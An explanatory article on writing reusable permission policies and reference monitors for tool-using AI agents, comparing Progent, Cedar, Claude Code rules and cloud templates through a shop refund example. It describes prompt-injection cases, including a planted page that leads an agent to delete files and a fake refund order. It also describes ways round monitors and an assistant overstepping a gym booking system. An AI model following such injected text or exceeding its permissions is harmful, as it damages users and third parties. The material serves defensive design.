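# Reusable policy templates for limiting the permissions of tool-using AI agents

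## What does it mean to limit an AI agent's permissions?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools. A tool is a software function, such as one that searches the web, reads a mailbox, or moves money. Because tools act on real accounts and data, someone has to set rules for which tools a given agent may use and with what arguments. These rules make up the agent's policy. A tool call is a single request by the agent to run a named function with given arguments. Under the policy, each call is allowed, denied, or held until a person approves it.

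An administrator can write a policy by hand, a user can create one by clicking through permission prompts, or a language model can draft one for each request. Organisations can also start from a policy template, a reusable policy with blanks that each organisation fills in for its own deployment. It is still unknown whether templates lead to fewer wrong permissions than the alternatives, and finding out requires a fairly exact definition of a wrong permission.

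### From request to tool call

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the usual agent design, which has a language model, a set of tools and a context. The context is a running text that holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, and every tool call so far with its result. At each step, the software around the model gives it the whole context, and the model produces either a final answer or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and starts the next step.

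An online shop might have a customer-support agent with four tools: `read_ticket`, `search_orders`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The agent's run might go as follows.

1. The shop's system asks the agent to deal with ticket 812. The model produces a call to `read_ticket` with the argument 812, and the customer's message comes back.
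2. The model calls `search_orders` with her email address. The result shows order 4471, one kettle, €45.
3. The model calls `issue_refund` for order 4471 and €45, and the payment system confirms.
4. The model calls `send_email` to tell her, then gives its final answer: ticket resolved.

At every step, the model has only produced text. Separate software turned that text into a payment, and a check can run before it does so. A reference monitor is a component outside the agent that checks every tool call against the policy before the call runs. At step 3, the monitor receives the tool's name, the order number and the amount. It then allows the call, refuses it, or holds it for a member of staff, and the model continues from the response it receives.

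Instructing the model never to refund more than €100 would give the shop only weak protection, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains. A model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets 1% through, and attackers can search systematically for inputs that look harmless but produce a violation. Engineers can sometimes prove that conventional software will always enforce a rule, but nobody can prove this for a language model. A few lines of ordinary code that check the refund amount against the €100 limit avoid these problems.

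The monitor has to check every call, a requirement known in security engineering as complete mediation, and each call has to show what the agent is trying to do. This is easy with a refund tool, because the arguments include the order and the amount. It is much harder with an agent that operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues think it senseless to write policy at that level. They point instead to ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that checks the web requests the clicks produce.

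Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which programs called servers offer tools to agents. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. According to the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the model sends a call to a client library, which translates it into a protocol message. The message then goes to a server, which matches it to a tool, and the result returns by the same route. In the revision of 28 July 2026, described on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request travels on its own, with the tool's name in a header and the arguments in the body, so a monitor between client and server can read both from a single message.

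MCP thus gives tool calls a common form, which makes them easier to check, but it does not supply the policy. In May 2026, before the July revision, the NSA noted that authorisation in MCP was optional and that many implementations left out authentication. A server that a user had approved could often change its capabilities without new approval. The protocol's developers acknowledge in their documentation, which the NSA quotes, that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

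### Least privilege and over-privilege

The usual standard for how much to grant is the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Accidents were as much a reason for it as attacks, because a program with fewer permissions does less damage when it goes wrong.

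Let G be the set of tool calls that a policy allows, and N the set that the task needs. Under this principle, over-privilege is G \ N, the calls that the policy allows but the task does not need. The opposite error is N \ G, the calls that the task needs but the policy blocks. A fair count of permission errors has to include both, because the easiest way to reduce over-privilege is to use a stricter policy that also blocks more of the calls the task needs.

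The excess looks very different depending on whether we count tools or calls. The shop granted its agent four tools and ticket 812 used all four, so a count of tools shows no over-privilege.

| Tool | What ticket 812 needs | What an unconditional grant allows |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | ticket 812 | every customer's tickets |
| `search_orders` | this customer's orders | the whole order database |
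| `issue_refund` | €45 on order 4471 | any sum on any order |
| `send_email` | one message to this customer | any message to any address |

N also changes with the task. The next customer may only want to know where his parcel is, and then N contains no refund. A standing policy, which its author fixes in advance for many tasks, has to cover them all. If the tasks need N₁, …, Nₙ, then a fixed G must contain the union of these sets, and the over-privilege on task i includes at least (N₁ ∪ … ∪ Nₙ) \ Nᵢ. Some excess therefore remains even when the author makes no mistake, unless the rules can refer to facts about the ticket at hand. A task-specific policy, written for one request, can in principle eliminate the excess, provided that whoever or whatever writes it gets N right.

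Over-privilege in actual deployments is often much cruder than this. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that agents by default had full access to all their tools and data and could call any tool at any time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the everyday examples of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The NSA describes how users of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave its tools blanket access to act for them. The tools could end up with read and write access to both private and public repositories, so a malicious or compromised tool could copy private material into public view.

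### What permissions guard against

Excess authority is dangerous even in a program that nobody has broken into. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a directory where the system also kept its billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone else steers into using its authority for them.

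The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a modern version. An organisation grants a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off because the agent is allowed to do these things and the logs show a trusted identity. The shop's agent is in the same position because it can issue refunds and reads messages from customers, who cannot issue refunds themselves.

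The most common way to confuse an agent is prompt injection, in which content the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to redirect it. It works because the model receives its whole context as one text, without a firm line between material to read and instructions to follow. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent news, the agent fetches a page planted by an attacker, and a hidden instruction on the page leads the agent to delete the user's files. In the shop, the planted text could be a ticket containing a fake notice from management that orders a €900 refund. Kim and colleagues also describe a less obvious variant in which the attacker gives the agent no orders. The user asks the agent to find and follow an installation guide, and the agent finds one supplied by the attacker.

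Agents can also do damage without any attacker through overreach, which means taking actions that go beyond what the user asked for. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A rule limiting the assistant to its own user's bookings would have covered the removal, assuming the monitor could distinguish between different kinds of requests to the booking system.

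The model may also make simple mistakes. It may read order 4471 as 4417 and refund the wrong customer, or fill in missing information with a plausible but wrong order number.

The monitor can block a forbidden action without identifying its cause. If the limit is €100, it blocks a €900 refund whether the agent followed a planted instruction, was overzealous or misplaced a decimal point. This is probably the best argument for permissions over defences that try to recognise malicious text, since those must handle every new phrasing of an attack and do nothing about the other two causes.

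But a better policy can prevent only the harm done through calls in G \ N, because blocking calls in N would also block the job. A customer who lies about a cracked kettle gets €45 through a call that the agent must be able to make. An attacker who learns of the €100 ceiling can ask for €99. An email can go to the right person and still carry a phishing link if the agent copied the text from a page that an attacker controls, which Kim and colleagues call an unsafe data flow. Lower ceilings and narrower recipient lists reduce the possible harm in such cases, but they also block some legitimate work.

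### Who knows what the agent needs?

Least privilege assumes that somebody can specify N, which is reasonable for conventional software. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of Android, where an app usually has one purpose. The developer knows that purpose and chooses permissions from a fixed list, and the user sees the chosen permissions at installation. Anyone can examine the app's code to check whether it needs the permissions it requests.

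A general-purpose agent has no single purpose and no fixed program to inspect, only a request typed in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues consider the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (GitLab is another site for managing code, and an issue is a numbered discussion on it.) The right policy, which nobody could have written before the request arrived, lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but gives it no access to anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser session.

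Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. One option is to wipe the agent's context and create a new policy, which is safe but discards what the agent had learned. The other is to revise the policy with the old context in place, but by then the context may contain text from strangers, who could use it to influence the agent's permissions.

Letting the user decide may not help. Kim and colleagues assume a user with no security expertise, who may not know whether a particular tool call is safe, and they think foreseeing everything a request could cause is far beyond such a user's ability. For example, a request to find and follow a program's installation instructions lets whoever wrote them choose the commands the agent runs, though it sounds harmless to most people.

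This specification problem is harder for some agents than for others. The support agent is much more like the Android app than like the general assistant, because the shop knows what the agent is for, can name its four tools, and can set a refund limit before the first ticket comes in. Templates look most promising in cases like this, where other shops with support agents need much the same rules with different numbers. It is far less clear what a template would contain for an assistant that may have to book a gym class in the morning and edit code in the afternoon.

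On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced joint guidance with the NSA and its Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British partners (CISA, 2026). The agencies recommend giving each agent only the minimum privileges for its task, but they do not say how an organisation should work out that minimum for a particular agent. They also want a central decision point to verify authorisation at every request. One of their scenarios illustrates the danger of checking only at start-up: an attacker compromises a scheduling component in a support-ticket system, the agent keeps relying on its stored approvals, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies say that high-impact actions should wait for human approval, and that the designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. They also advise using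 agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a description that `issue_refund` barely fits.

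## How do policy languages say which tool calls are allowed?

A policy can block only the calls that its author has a way of describing, so much depends on what the rules can refer to. The crudest policy is a list of tool names. For the shop's support agent it would be:

```
allow read_ticket, search_orders, issue_refund, send_email
```

A monitor enforcing this list checks the name of the tool but not the arguments. If the shop's systems also offer a tool for closing customer accounts, the agent cannot use it. But the agent can refund €9,000 on order 4471, because `issue_refund` is on the list.

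A condition on the arguments stops that call:

```
allow issue_refund when 0 < amount and amount ≤ 100
```

A refund of €45 on order 4417 still goes through, although that order belongs to a customer who never complained. The call contains an order number and an amount, and neither shows whose order it is. To check that, the rule has to use facts from outside the call, about who is acting and on what:

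```
allow issue_refund
  when the caller is the support agent
  and the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket
  and 0 < amount and amount ≤ 100
  and amount ≤ the price of the order
```

The monitor now has to look up the order's owner in the shop's order database and the customer's identity in its ticket system. If the monitor took either from the model, an attacker could plant an instruction that makes the model supply a name that satisfies the rule.

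Even this version allows the same €45 refund twice, because the monitor checks each call separately. The shop could prevent this by recording past refunds on the order and adding a condition on their total. Otherwise, the monitor needs a stateful policy, whose decisions depend on earlier tool calls and their results.

### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a language for rules about arguments. Progent is a reference monitor, and its policies are lists of rules in this form:

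```
effect tool when { conditions }, fallback
```

Each Progent rule has an effect, either `allow` or `forbid`, and covers one named tool. Its conditions are tests on that tool's arguments, and all of them must hold for the rule to apply. A test can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, check the length of an array or match text against a pattern, and a rule can combine tests with "and", "or" and "not". As a fallback when it blocks a call, Progent can end the agent's run, leave the next step to the user, or return an error message to the agent. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason for the block and suggests trying other tools or arguments, so the agent can continue the task.

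Suppose the shop is in dispute with a bank over orders 4380 and 4402, and wants a member of staff to look at any refund on them. Its policy might be:

```
allow  issue_refund when { 0 < amount and amount ≤ 100 },
       return "The limit is €100"
forbid issue_refund when { order in [4380, 4402] },
       request user inspection
```

When a call arrives, Progent selects the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules before the allow rules, whatever order the policy author wrote them in. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it blocks the call (default deny).

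When an agent requests a €45 refund on order 4471, Progent checks the forbid rule first. That rule does not apply because 4471 is not on its list. The allow rule does apply because €45 is within the limit, so the call runs unchanged. If the agent requests the same refund on order 4402, the forbid rule applies, and Progent notifies a member of staff without checking the allow rule, which would have let the call through.

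A refund of €900 on order 4471 matches neither rule, so Progent blocks it by default. But the agent does not receive the shop's message about the limit. In Shi and colleagues' algorithm, only a forbid rule's fallback runs, and a call that fails the conditions of every allow rule gets the general default. To send its own message, the shop has to add a forbid rule for amounts over €100.

### Is one policy narrower than another?

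Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. If P(c) is what comes out of the monitor when call c goes in, then

A(P) = { c : P(c) = c },

the calls that come out unchanged. This is the set G in the definition of over-privilege, so a policy's over-privilege on a task is A(P) \ N.

Anyone who approves a change from policy P to P′ will want to know whether P′ allows something that P did not. Shi and colleagues call the change a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and an expansion otherwise. They need the distinction because in Progent a language model can revise the policy while the agent works, and by default only narrowings take effect without approval. The test works for any two policies in the language, including those people wrote by hand.

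There are far too many possible calls to check one at a time. Progent instead turns each policy's rules for a given tool into a formula Φ over the tool's arguments. Φ_P(v) is true when no forbid rule's conditions hold for the values v and at least one allow rule's conditions do. Containment then means that, for every tool and all values v,

Φ_P′(v) ⇒ Φ_P(v).

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can check this. It is a program that determines whether any values satisfy a given set of logical and arithmetical constraints. Here it can look for values that make Φ_P′ true and Φ_P false, which would describe a call that only the new policy allows. If there are none, the change is a narrowing.

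Suppose P allows refunds where 0 < amount ≤ 100, and a proposed policy P′ allows refunds where amount ≤ 50. The solver searches for an amount that P′ allows and P rejects, such as −20. P′ is therefore an expansion, even though its upper limit is lower. It could also be harmful, since some payment systems might treat a refund of −€20 as a charge. If P′ instead allowed refunds where 0 < amount ≤ 50, the solver would find no amount that P′ allows and P rejects, so the change would be a narrowing.

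A change that removes one permission and adds another also counts as an expansion. If P allows up to €100 on order 4471 only, and P′ allows up to €20 on any order, then P′ has a much lower limit, but somebody still has to approve P′ because it permits €10 on order 4417, which P did not.

The test compares policies only with each other, not with what the task requires. If P lets the agent email anyone, a P′ that does the same passes as a narrowing, even if the task involves no email.

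### Organisation-wide rules

An organisation may want some rules to hold for every agent and every task, whatever a developer or user adds later. Progent offers generic policies for this, which people write by hand and which stay fixed during a run. An organisation can rank several of these policies by authority. Progent checks each call against them from the highest rank down and follows the first one with a rule that matches.

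Head office can therefore forbid refunds above €100 and be sure that no branch policy will allow them. Shi and colleagues make the stronger claim that adding a lower policy never allows a call outside A(P_generic), but their algorithm does not guarantee this. Suppose the head-office policy consists of that one forbid rule. By itself it allows nothing, because it contains no allow rules and the default is to block. If it is combined with a branch policy that allows refunds up to €100, the combined policy allows a €45 refund, which the head-office policy alone would have blocked. Head office can be sure only that the calls it explicitly forbids stay blocked.

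Head-office allow rules have the opposite problem. If head office allows refunds up to €100, a cautious branch cannot forbid those over €50, because an €80 refund matches the head-office rule and Progent allows it without checking the branch's policy. An organisation using Progent's layers would probably do best to write its general policy mostly as prohibitions and keep general allow rules for calls that no branch would want to block.

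### Allow, ask and deny

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, settles conflicts between layers differently. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule lets a call run without manual approval, an ask rule requires the user to confirm it, and a deny rule blocks it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if one rule denies all commands for Amazon's cloud and another allows a single harmless one, the harmless command stays blocked.

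Anthropic explains that Claude Code's rules can come from four settings files with different scopes and from managed settings, which an organisation's administrators control. A deny rule at any of these levels blocks the call, so individual users can tighten what their organisation allows, which a branch using Progent's layers cannot do. When a programmer opens somebody else's project, the project's deny and ask rules take effect immediately, but its allow rules take effect only after the programmer confirms that the folder is trustworthy.

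Users can install add-ons called mods, which can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and the session does not use a Team or Enterprise login.

Claude Code's settings files cannot express the refund rule because they can control an MCP tool only as a whole. Suppose a shop employee connects Claude Code to an MCP server called `shop`. In a settings file, the employee can allow, deny or ask about all calls to `mcp__shop__issue_refund`, but Claude Code skips any rule there that adds a condition on an MCP tool's arguments. Deny rules on the command line can include such a condition, but it can match only an exact value or a wildcard pattern, so it cannot express "more than €100". Anthropic excludes these conditions from all allow rules, reasoning that one acceptable argument does not make the whole call safe.

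A shop that needs the numerical limit can write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can block the call. Hooks also help with shell commands, where rules match the text of the command. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command is not a security boundary, because the agent can start the same program in other ways.

Claude Code also has a different default from Progent. When no rule matches a shell command, Claude Code in Manual mode normally asks the user, although a built-in set of read-only commands runs without a prompt. An incomplete policy therefore leads mainly to more questions for the user in Claude Code, whereas in Progent it blocks work.

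### Cedar

Neither Progent's rules nor Claude Code's can look up whose order 4471 is. Cedar can express that condition. It is an open-source authorisation language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present as a way to keep access rules out of an application's own code. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids. It can name a principal (who is acting), an action, and a resource (what the action affects), and can add conditions on their attributes or on the context, a record of further facts about the request. With amounts in cents, the shop's rule becomes:

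```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  resource is Order &&
  resource.customer == context.ticketCustomer &&
  0 < context.amount &&
  context.amount <= 10000 &&
  context.amount <= resource.price
};
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. The order of the policies and who wrote them don't matter, so nobody can override a forbid policy by adding a permit. AWS suggests using a forbid policy to switch off a faulty refund tool while the other tools keep working.

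Cedar's handling of errors can let through calls that a policy was meant to forbid. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that if a policy fails during evaluation, Cedar ignores it when making the decision. Suppose the shop forbids refunds on orders whose `disputed` attribute is true, but some old orders have no such attribute. On those orders, the forbid policy fails, Cedar ignores it, and the permit above can let the refund through. Cedar's documentation says that the response lists any policies that failed, but someone has to check that list to notice the failure.

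An optional validator can catch this mistake before the policy goes into use. It checks policies against a schema that describes the application's actions, resource types and attributes, and it rejects a policy that reads an optional attribute without first testing whether it is present. Cutler and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the validator works as intended, that Cedar denies by default, and that forbid overrides permit. In the process, they found several bugs in their design.

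AWS uses Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, where an agent's tool calls pass through a gateway. Policies there must be validated against a schema. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the service generates this schema from the gateway's list of MCP tools, so policies have to match the tools the gateway offers. In AWS's example of disabling a refund tool, however, the resource is the gateway, not the order. With policies like this, a shop that wants to check who owns an order has to include the owner in the request or leave the check to the payment system.

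### Rules about what tools do

All these rules take the tool at its word. If `search_orders` has a hidden function that sends customer records to a stranger, no condition on its arguments will help. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, therefore write rules about what a tool does when somebody runs and inspects it. They collect evidence from the tool's description, from the requests it makes to the operating system, from its effects in a mock environment and from its source code. Software turns the evidence into facts, and the rules draw conclusions from them. One of their sample rules reads:

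```
deny(Tool) :-
    capability(Tool, shell_exec),
    network_access(Tool).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network. The rule is written in Answer Set Programming, a kind of logic programming in which the programmer states conditions and a solver works out what follows from them.

ToolGuardian uses such rules first to decide whether to admit a tool, and later to judge calls during a task, when the rules can refer to the order of calls. In one example, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools are benign and the task permits each step, but a rule blocks the sequence because the update could carry the records outside the organisation. On every ticket, the support agent similarly searches the orders and then sends an email. The shop would need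 an exception for emails to the customer who placed the order, and ToolGuardian's rules can include such exceptions.

Ravindran and Deochake tested admission on 16 tools, eight of which were malicious versions of real ones. The logic rules first used descriptions, operating-system requests and observed effects, and they rejected six of the malicious tools and admitted all eight benign ones with restrictions. Adding evidence from the source code did not improve decisions overall. The rules caught a seventh malicious tool but wrongly rejected two benign ones, because some legitimate tools have abilities that look dangerous.

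Ravindran and Deochake then wrote three versions of the run-time policy, using logic rules, ordinary Python code and instructions to a language model. All three classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, so the choice of language made no difference to accuracy on this small test. But when the researchers removed the rules about sequences from the Python version, it allowed four unsafe workflows. The perfect scores are weak evidence for ToolGuardian because, as the researchers acknowledge, they designed the scenarios together with the rules.

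### What does expressiveness cost?

Finer rules can block more bad calls, but a more expressive language is usually harder to analyse. Cutler and colleagues want a policy language to be expressive, fast, safe to write in and open to precise analysis, and they see expressiveness as in tension with the other three goals. Their language, Cedar, therefore has no general loops and lets a policy multiply a number only by a constant. With these limits, a solver can always determine whether two Cedar policies allow the same requests. Such checks took 75.1 milliseconds on average on the policies of their sample applications.

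One example concerns TinyTodo, a small shared to-do list application. Any user may create lists and see the lists they own, but a separate rule forbids interns from creating lists. When a programmer tries to combine the two rules into one, the solver compares the versions and produces a counterexample in which an intern called Aaron can see his own lists under the old rules but not under the new one. The mistake blocks legitimate work without creating a security hole, so a test suite containing only attacks would miss it.

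A Claude Code hook, at the other extreme, is an ordinary program, so it can check anything that a program can compute, including the order's owner and every earlier refund. But no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs allow the same calls, so an organisation that uses hooks has to rely on testing and code review. The support agent doesn't seem to need a hook, because its refund rule uses only a few comparisons and two facts from the shop's records, all of which fit within Cedar's restrictions.

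There is much less evidence on readability. Cutler and colleagues judge Cedar to be at least as readable as two other policy languages, OpenFGA and Rego, but call that judgement subjective. Short rules can also mislead. In Claude Code, `Bash(ls *)` covers the command `ls`, but without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also covers `lsof`, a different program. In an allow rule for editing files, the pattern `src/**` covers only the `src` folder at the top of the working directory, while in a deny rule it covers folders of that name at any depth. Matching more folders in deny rules is safer, but readers can't tell this difference from the rule alone.

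## What is a policy template?

Some parts of the shop's refund rule would suit almost any shop, such as the condition that the order must belong to the customer who opened the ticket. But another shop, or another team in the same shop, may want a limit other than €100. A policy template keeps the common part and has a named blank, called a parameter, wherever deployments differ. Filling in the parameters, called instantiation, turns the template into a policy that a monitor can enforce.

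A policy template is a policy with parameters whose permitted values are set by its author. Choosing a value for each parameter produces a specific policy, which allows a certain set of tool calls. The policy's over-privilege on a task is the set of calls it allows that the task does not need. An error in the template affects every deployment that uses it, while an error in the chosen values affects only one.

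However a team fills in the blanks, its policy cannot allow a call outside

⋃ A(T(θ)), taken over all θ in Θ.

If this union contains no refund on a stranger's order, no team using the template can permit one by accident.

People often use "template" loosely for other kinds of reusable permissions. A role, such as "refund clerk", is a named set of permissions that an administrator assigns to people or programs, and everyone in the role gets the same set. A preset, such as a read-only mode, is a finished policy that a user picks as a whole. A copied example is text that someone pastes from documentation and edits. They can change any part of it, including conditions that should never change, and may not record where it came from.

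A provider-managed policy is a ready-made policy that the company running the service writes and updates. Because all customers share the same policy, it cannot name a particular customer's database table. Amazon Web Services' *Make your apps more secure* calls one such policy "excessively permissive" for a program that only reads and writes one table, and offers templates as the more restrictive alternative.

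### A refund template

The shop's template has three parameters: the customer, the amount above which a member of staff must approve a refund, and the maximum.

```
template refund(customer, approval_above, max_total)

total = this refund + earlier refunds on the order

allow issue_refund
  when the order belongs to {customer}
  and 0 < amount
  and total ≤ the price of the order
  and total ≤ {approval_above}

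hold issue_refund for staff approval
  when the order belongs to {customer}
  and 0 < amount
  and total ≤ the price of the order
  and {approval_above} < total ≤ {max_total}
```

The monitor blocks any refund that neither rule covers. Both limits apply to the total refunded on an order, because otherwise an agent could avoid approval by splitting an €80 refund into two of €40.

Suppose the kitchenware team requires approval above €50 and sets a maximum of €100, while the furniture team chooses €200 and €800. The same calls then have different outcomes:

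| Refund requested | Kitchenware agent | Furniture agent |
|---|---|---|
| €45 on order 4471, the cracked €45 kettle | allowed | allowed |
| another €45 on order 4471 | blocked | blocked |
| €80 on a €120 mixer | held for approval | allowed |
| €300 on a €650 table | blocked | held for approval |
| €900 on a €1,200 sofa | blocked | blocked |
| €45 on order 4417, which belongs to someone else | blocked | blocked |

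Without approval, the furniture agent can make every refund to a given customer that the kitchenware agent can. This follows from the approval thresholds alone, because when two policies cover the same customer, the one with the lower threshold allows no calls that the other doesn't. Anyone comparing two such instances of this template can therefore compare their thresholds instead of running a solver. But this comparison ignores calls held for approval. If the kitchenware team raised its maximum from €100 to €1,000, A(T(θ)) would stay the same, although staff could now approve much larger refunds.

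Instantiation happens in two steps because each team sets its limits once, but the customer changes with every ticket. The team's manager fills in the limits before the agent goes into service. When a ticket opens, the ticket system, not the agent, fills in the customer, so the policy does not have to cover every customer's orders at once.

### Which parts should be blanks?

More parameters make a template useful to more teams, but they also give each team more ways to misconfigure it. For example, the shop could make the ownership condition optional so that a team handling gifts could refund the recipient instead of the buyer. Any other team could then turn the condition off too. With enough parameters, a template allows almost any policy that the policy language can express, so it prevents few mistakes.

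Cedar allows placeholders only for the principal and the resource, and only in the opening part of a policy. Its documentation gives the example of a photo-sharing application with a Share button. The template behind the button permits some group to view and comment on the photos in some album, unless a photo is tagged as private. When a user shares a holiday album with friends and family, the application fills in the group and the album. The two permitted actions and the exception for private photos stay fixed.

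The customer in the refund template could be a Cedar placeholder if the shop's data recorded each order as a member of its customer:

```
permit (
  principal == ?principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order in ?resource
)
when {
  0 < context.amount &&
  context.total <= resource.price &&
  context.total <= principal.approvalAbove
};
```

Here `?principal` stands for a team's agent and `?resource` for the customer. The approval threshold cannot be a placeholder because it belongs in a condition, so the shop has to store it as an attribute of each agent. Anyone who can edit the agent's record can then raise the threshold without changing the policy. Cedar can also only allow or deny a request, so the shop would have to handle refunds that need approval in its own software, perhaps by defining a separate action for requesting a refund.

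AWS's Serverless Application Model (SAM), a tool for setting up programs that run in its cloud, comes with more than 70 policy templates. Many have a blank for the name of a single resource. For example, a developer who chooses `DynamoDBCrudPolicy` supplies the name of a database table, and SAM fills in the cloud region and account number. According to AWS's list of the templates, the resulting policy allows ten operations on that table, including reading, adding and deleting records.

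If the shop's `search_orders` tool were one of these programs, it would not need to delete anything. `DynamoDBReadPolicy`, which allows five operations for reading and describing a table, would fit better. The tool could still read every customer's orders, because the developer can specify the table but not the rows.

The fixed part of a template can also grant more access than its user expects. `LambdaInvokePolicy` lets one program start another, and it adds a wildcard after the name the developer enters. If the developer enters `refund`, the first program can start any program whose name begins with `refund`, including `refund-all`. Other SAM templates have no blanks and apply to every resource, which makes them presets under the definition used here. AWS suggests using a role when a program's needs are too specific for the predefined policies.

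Developers can publish SAM applications in a public repository for others to install. If an application in this repository uses policy templates, AWS does not ask customers for special acknowledgement before they deploy it. The template then acts partly as pre-approval, and people who install the application may never look at what it allows.

### Types, ranges and defaults

A template can check the values that people enter. Gatekeeper, a tool from the Open Policy Agent project, does this for rules about Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Open Policy Agent's *How to use Gatekeeper* describes a constraint template as a rule and a schema that sets the types of the rule's parameters. An administrator uses the template by writing a constraint, which supplies the parameter values and specifies the objects the rule applies to.

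The documentation's example is a template for required labels. Its rule computes

missing = required \ provided

and reports a violation if any label is missing. The administrator then writes a constraint that requires the label `gatekeeper` on every namespace, which is a named division of a Kubernetes system.

Kubernetes rejects a constraint if one of its parameters has the wrong type. Amazon's service for storing Cedar policies also returns an error if someone enters `AdminUsers` where the policy needs `Group::"AdminUsers"`, according to AWS's *Creating Amazon Verified Permissions template-linked policies*.

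But a value can have the right type and still be wrong. For example, an empty list of required labels has the right type, yet it requires no labels, so nothing can violate the constraint.

The shop should therefore set ranges as well as types. Head office might require

0 ≤ approval_above ≤ max_total ≤ €1,000.

This would catch a team that entered 5000 for its approval threshold because it was thinking in cents, but not a kitchenware manager who typed €80 instead of €50, since €80 is a reasonable threshold for some other team.

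The author also has to decide what happens when someone leaves a parameter blank. The approval threshold can safely default to zero, because a member of staff then has to approve every valid refund up to the maximum. The maximum probably should have no default, so that somebody has to set it. A missing customer must block the call, because treating it as "any customer" would allow refunds on every order in the database.

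Whether a default is safe depends on whether the rule restricts or grants access. In Gatekeeper, a constraint that does not specify which objects it covers applies to all of them. This is cautious because a constraint can only reject requests, and it rejects any that violate it unless configured otherwise. In a template that grants permissions, the same default would give access to everything.

### Linked policies and copies

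A policy made from a template can stay linked to it or become an independent copy. Cedar keeps the link, so when an administrator edits a template, every policy made from it uses the new text immediately. In Amazon's service, no one can edit a linked policy directly, so changes have to go through the template.

Suppose the first version of the refund template had left out the condition that the amount must be positive. Head office could fix the mistake for both teams in one edit if their policies were linked to the template, but if they were copies, it would have to find each one, including any that a team had since altered. The drawback of linking is that a bad edit also reaches every team at once.

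Linked policies also need maintenance. According to Cedar's documentation, when an employee changes roles, someone has to find that person's linked policies, archive them and create new ones. The documentation recommends archiving over deletion because investigators may later need to know who had permission to do what. The shop would have to do this work for every ticket, because each new customer needs another linked policy. If the ticket system failed to remove the policy when a ticket closed, the agent could keep issuing refunds to that customer.

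Microsoft Agent 365, a product for managing an organisation's AI agents, works more like a system of copies. An administrator chooses a template when activating an agent. According to Microsoft's *Agent templates*, later edits apply only to new activations, and administrators cannot apply a template to agents they have already approved. If an organisation tightens its template, its older agents therefore keep running under the looser version.

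Agent 365 templates are also closer to presets than to templates with parameters. Each one bundles policies from Microsoft's identity, data protection and security products. Microsoft's default policies are locked, and many of them concern logging, monitoring or the detection of suspicious activity. An organisation can add its own access policies, but an administrator must first create them in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. These policies work only if the agent signs in with its Entra identity. Microsoft warns that an administrator can still assign them to an agent that doesn't, but they may not be enforced when the agent runs.

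Microsoft's *Create and Apply Governance Templates for Agent Publishing and Activation* argues that templates make approvals consistent. Without them, one administrator might publish an agent with full access to the organisation's shared files and no audit log, while another imposes strict controls on a similar agent. This seems plausible, but Microsoft gives no figures for how often such inconsistencies occur or how much templates help. AWS and Microsoft have large template libraries, but this isn't evidence that templates reduce errors.

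### Sixteen policies for 32 tools

An organisation can also reuse a policy by attaching it to several tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) tries this with a catalogue of 16 policies for 32 tools. Ten of the tools represent common business functions, such as querying a database or sending email, and the other 22 mirror a coding agent's tools. One policy covers the coding tools for opening a file, searching text and finding files by name.

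These policies have no blanks. Each one records

- how sensitive the tool's data may be, on a scale from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted
- whether the tool's data must stay inside the organisation
- whether the tool sends data out
- which parts of the network it may run in
- how long a session may last
- which security controls apply, from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

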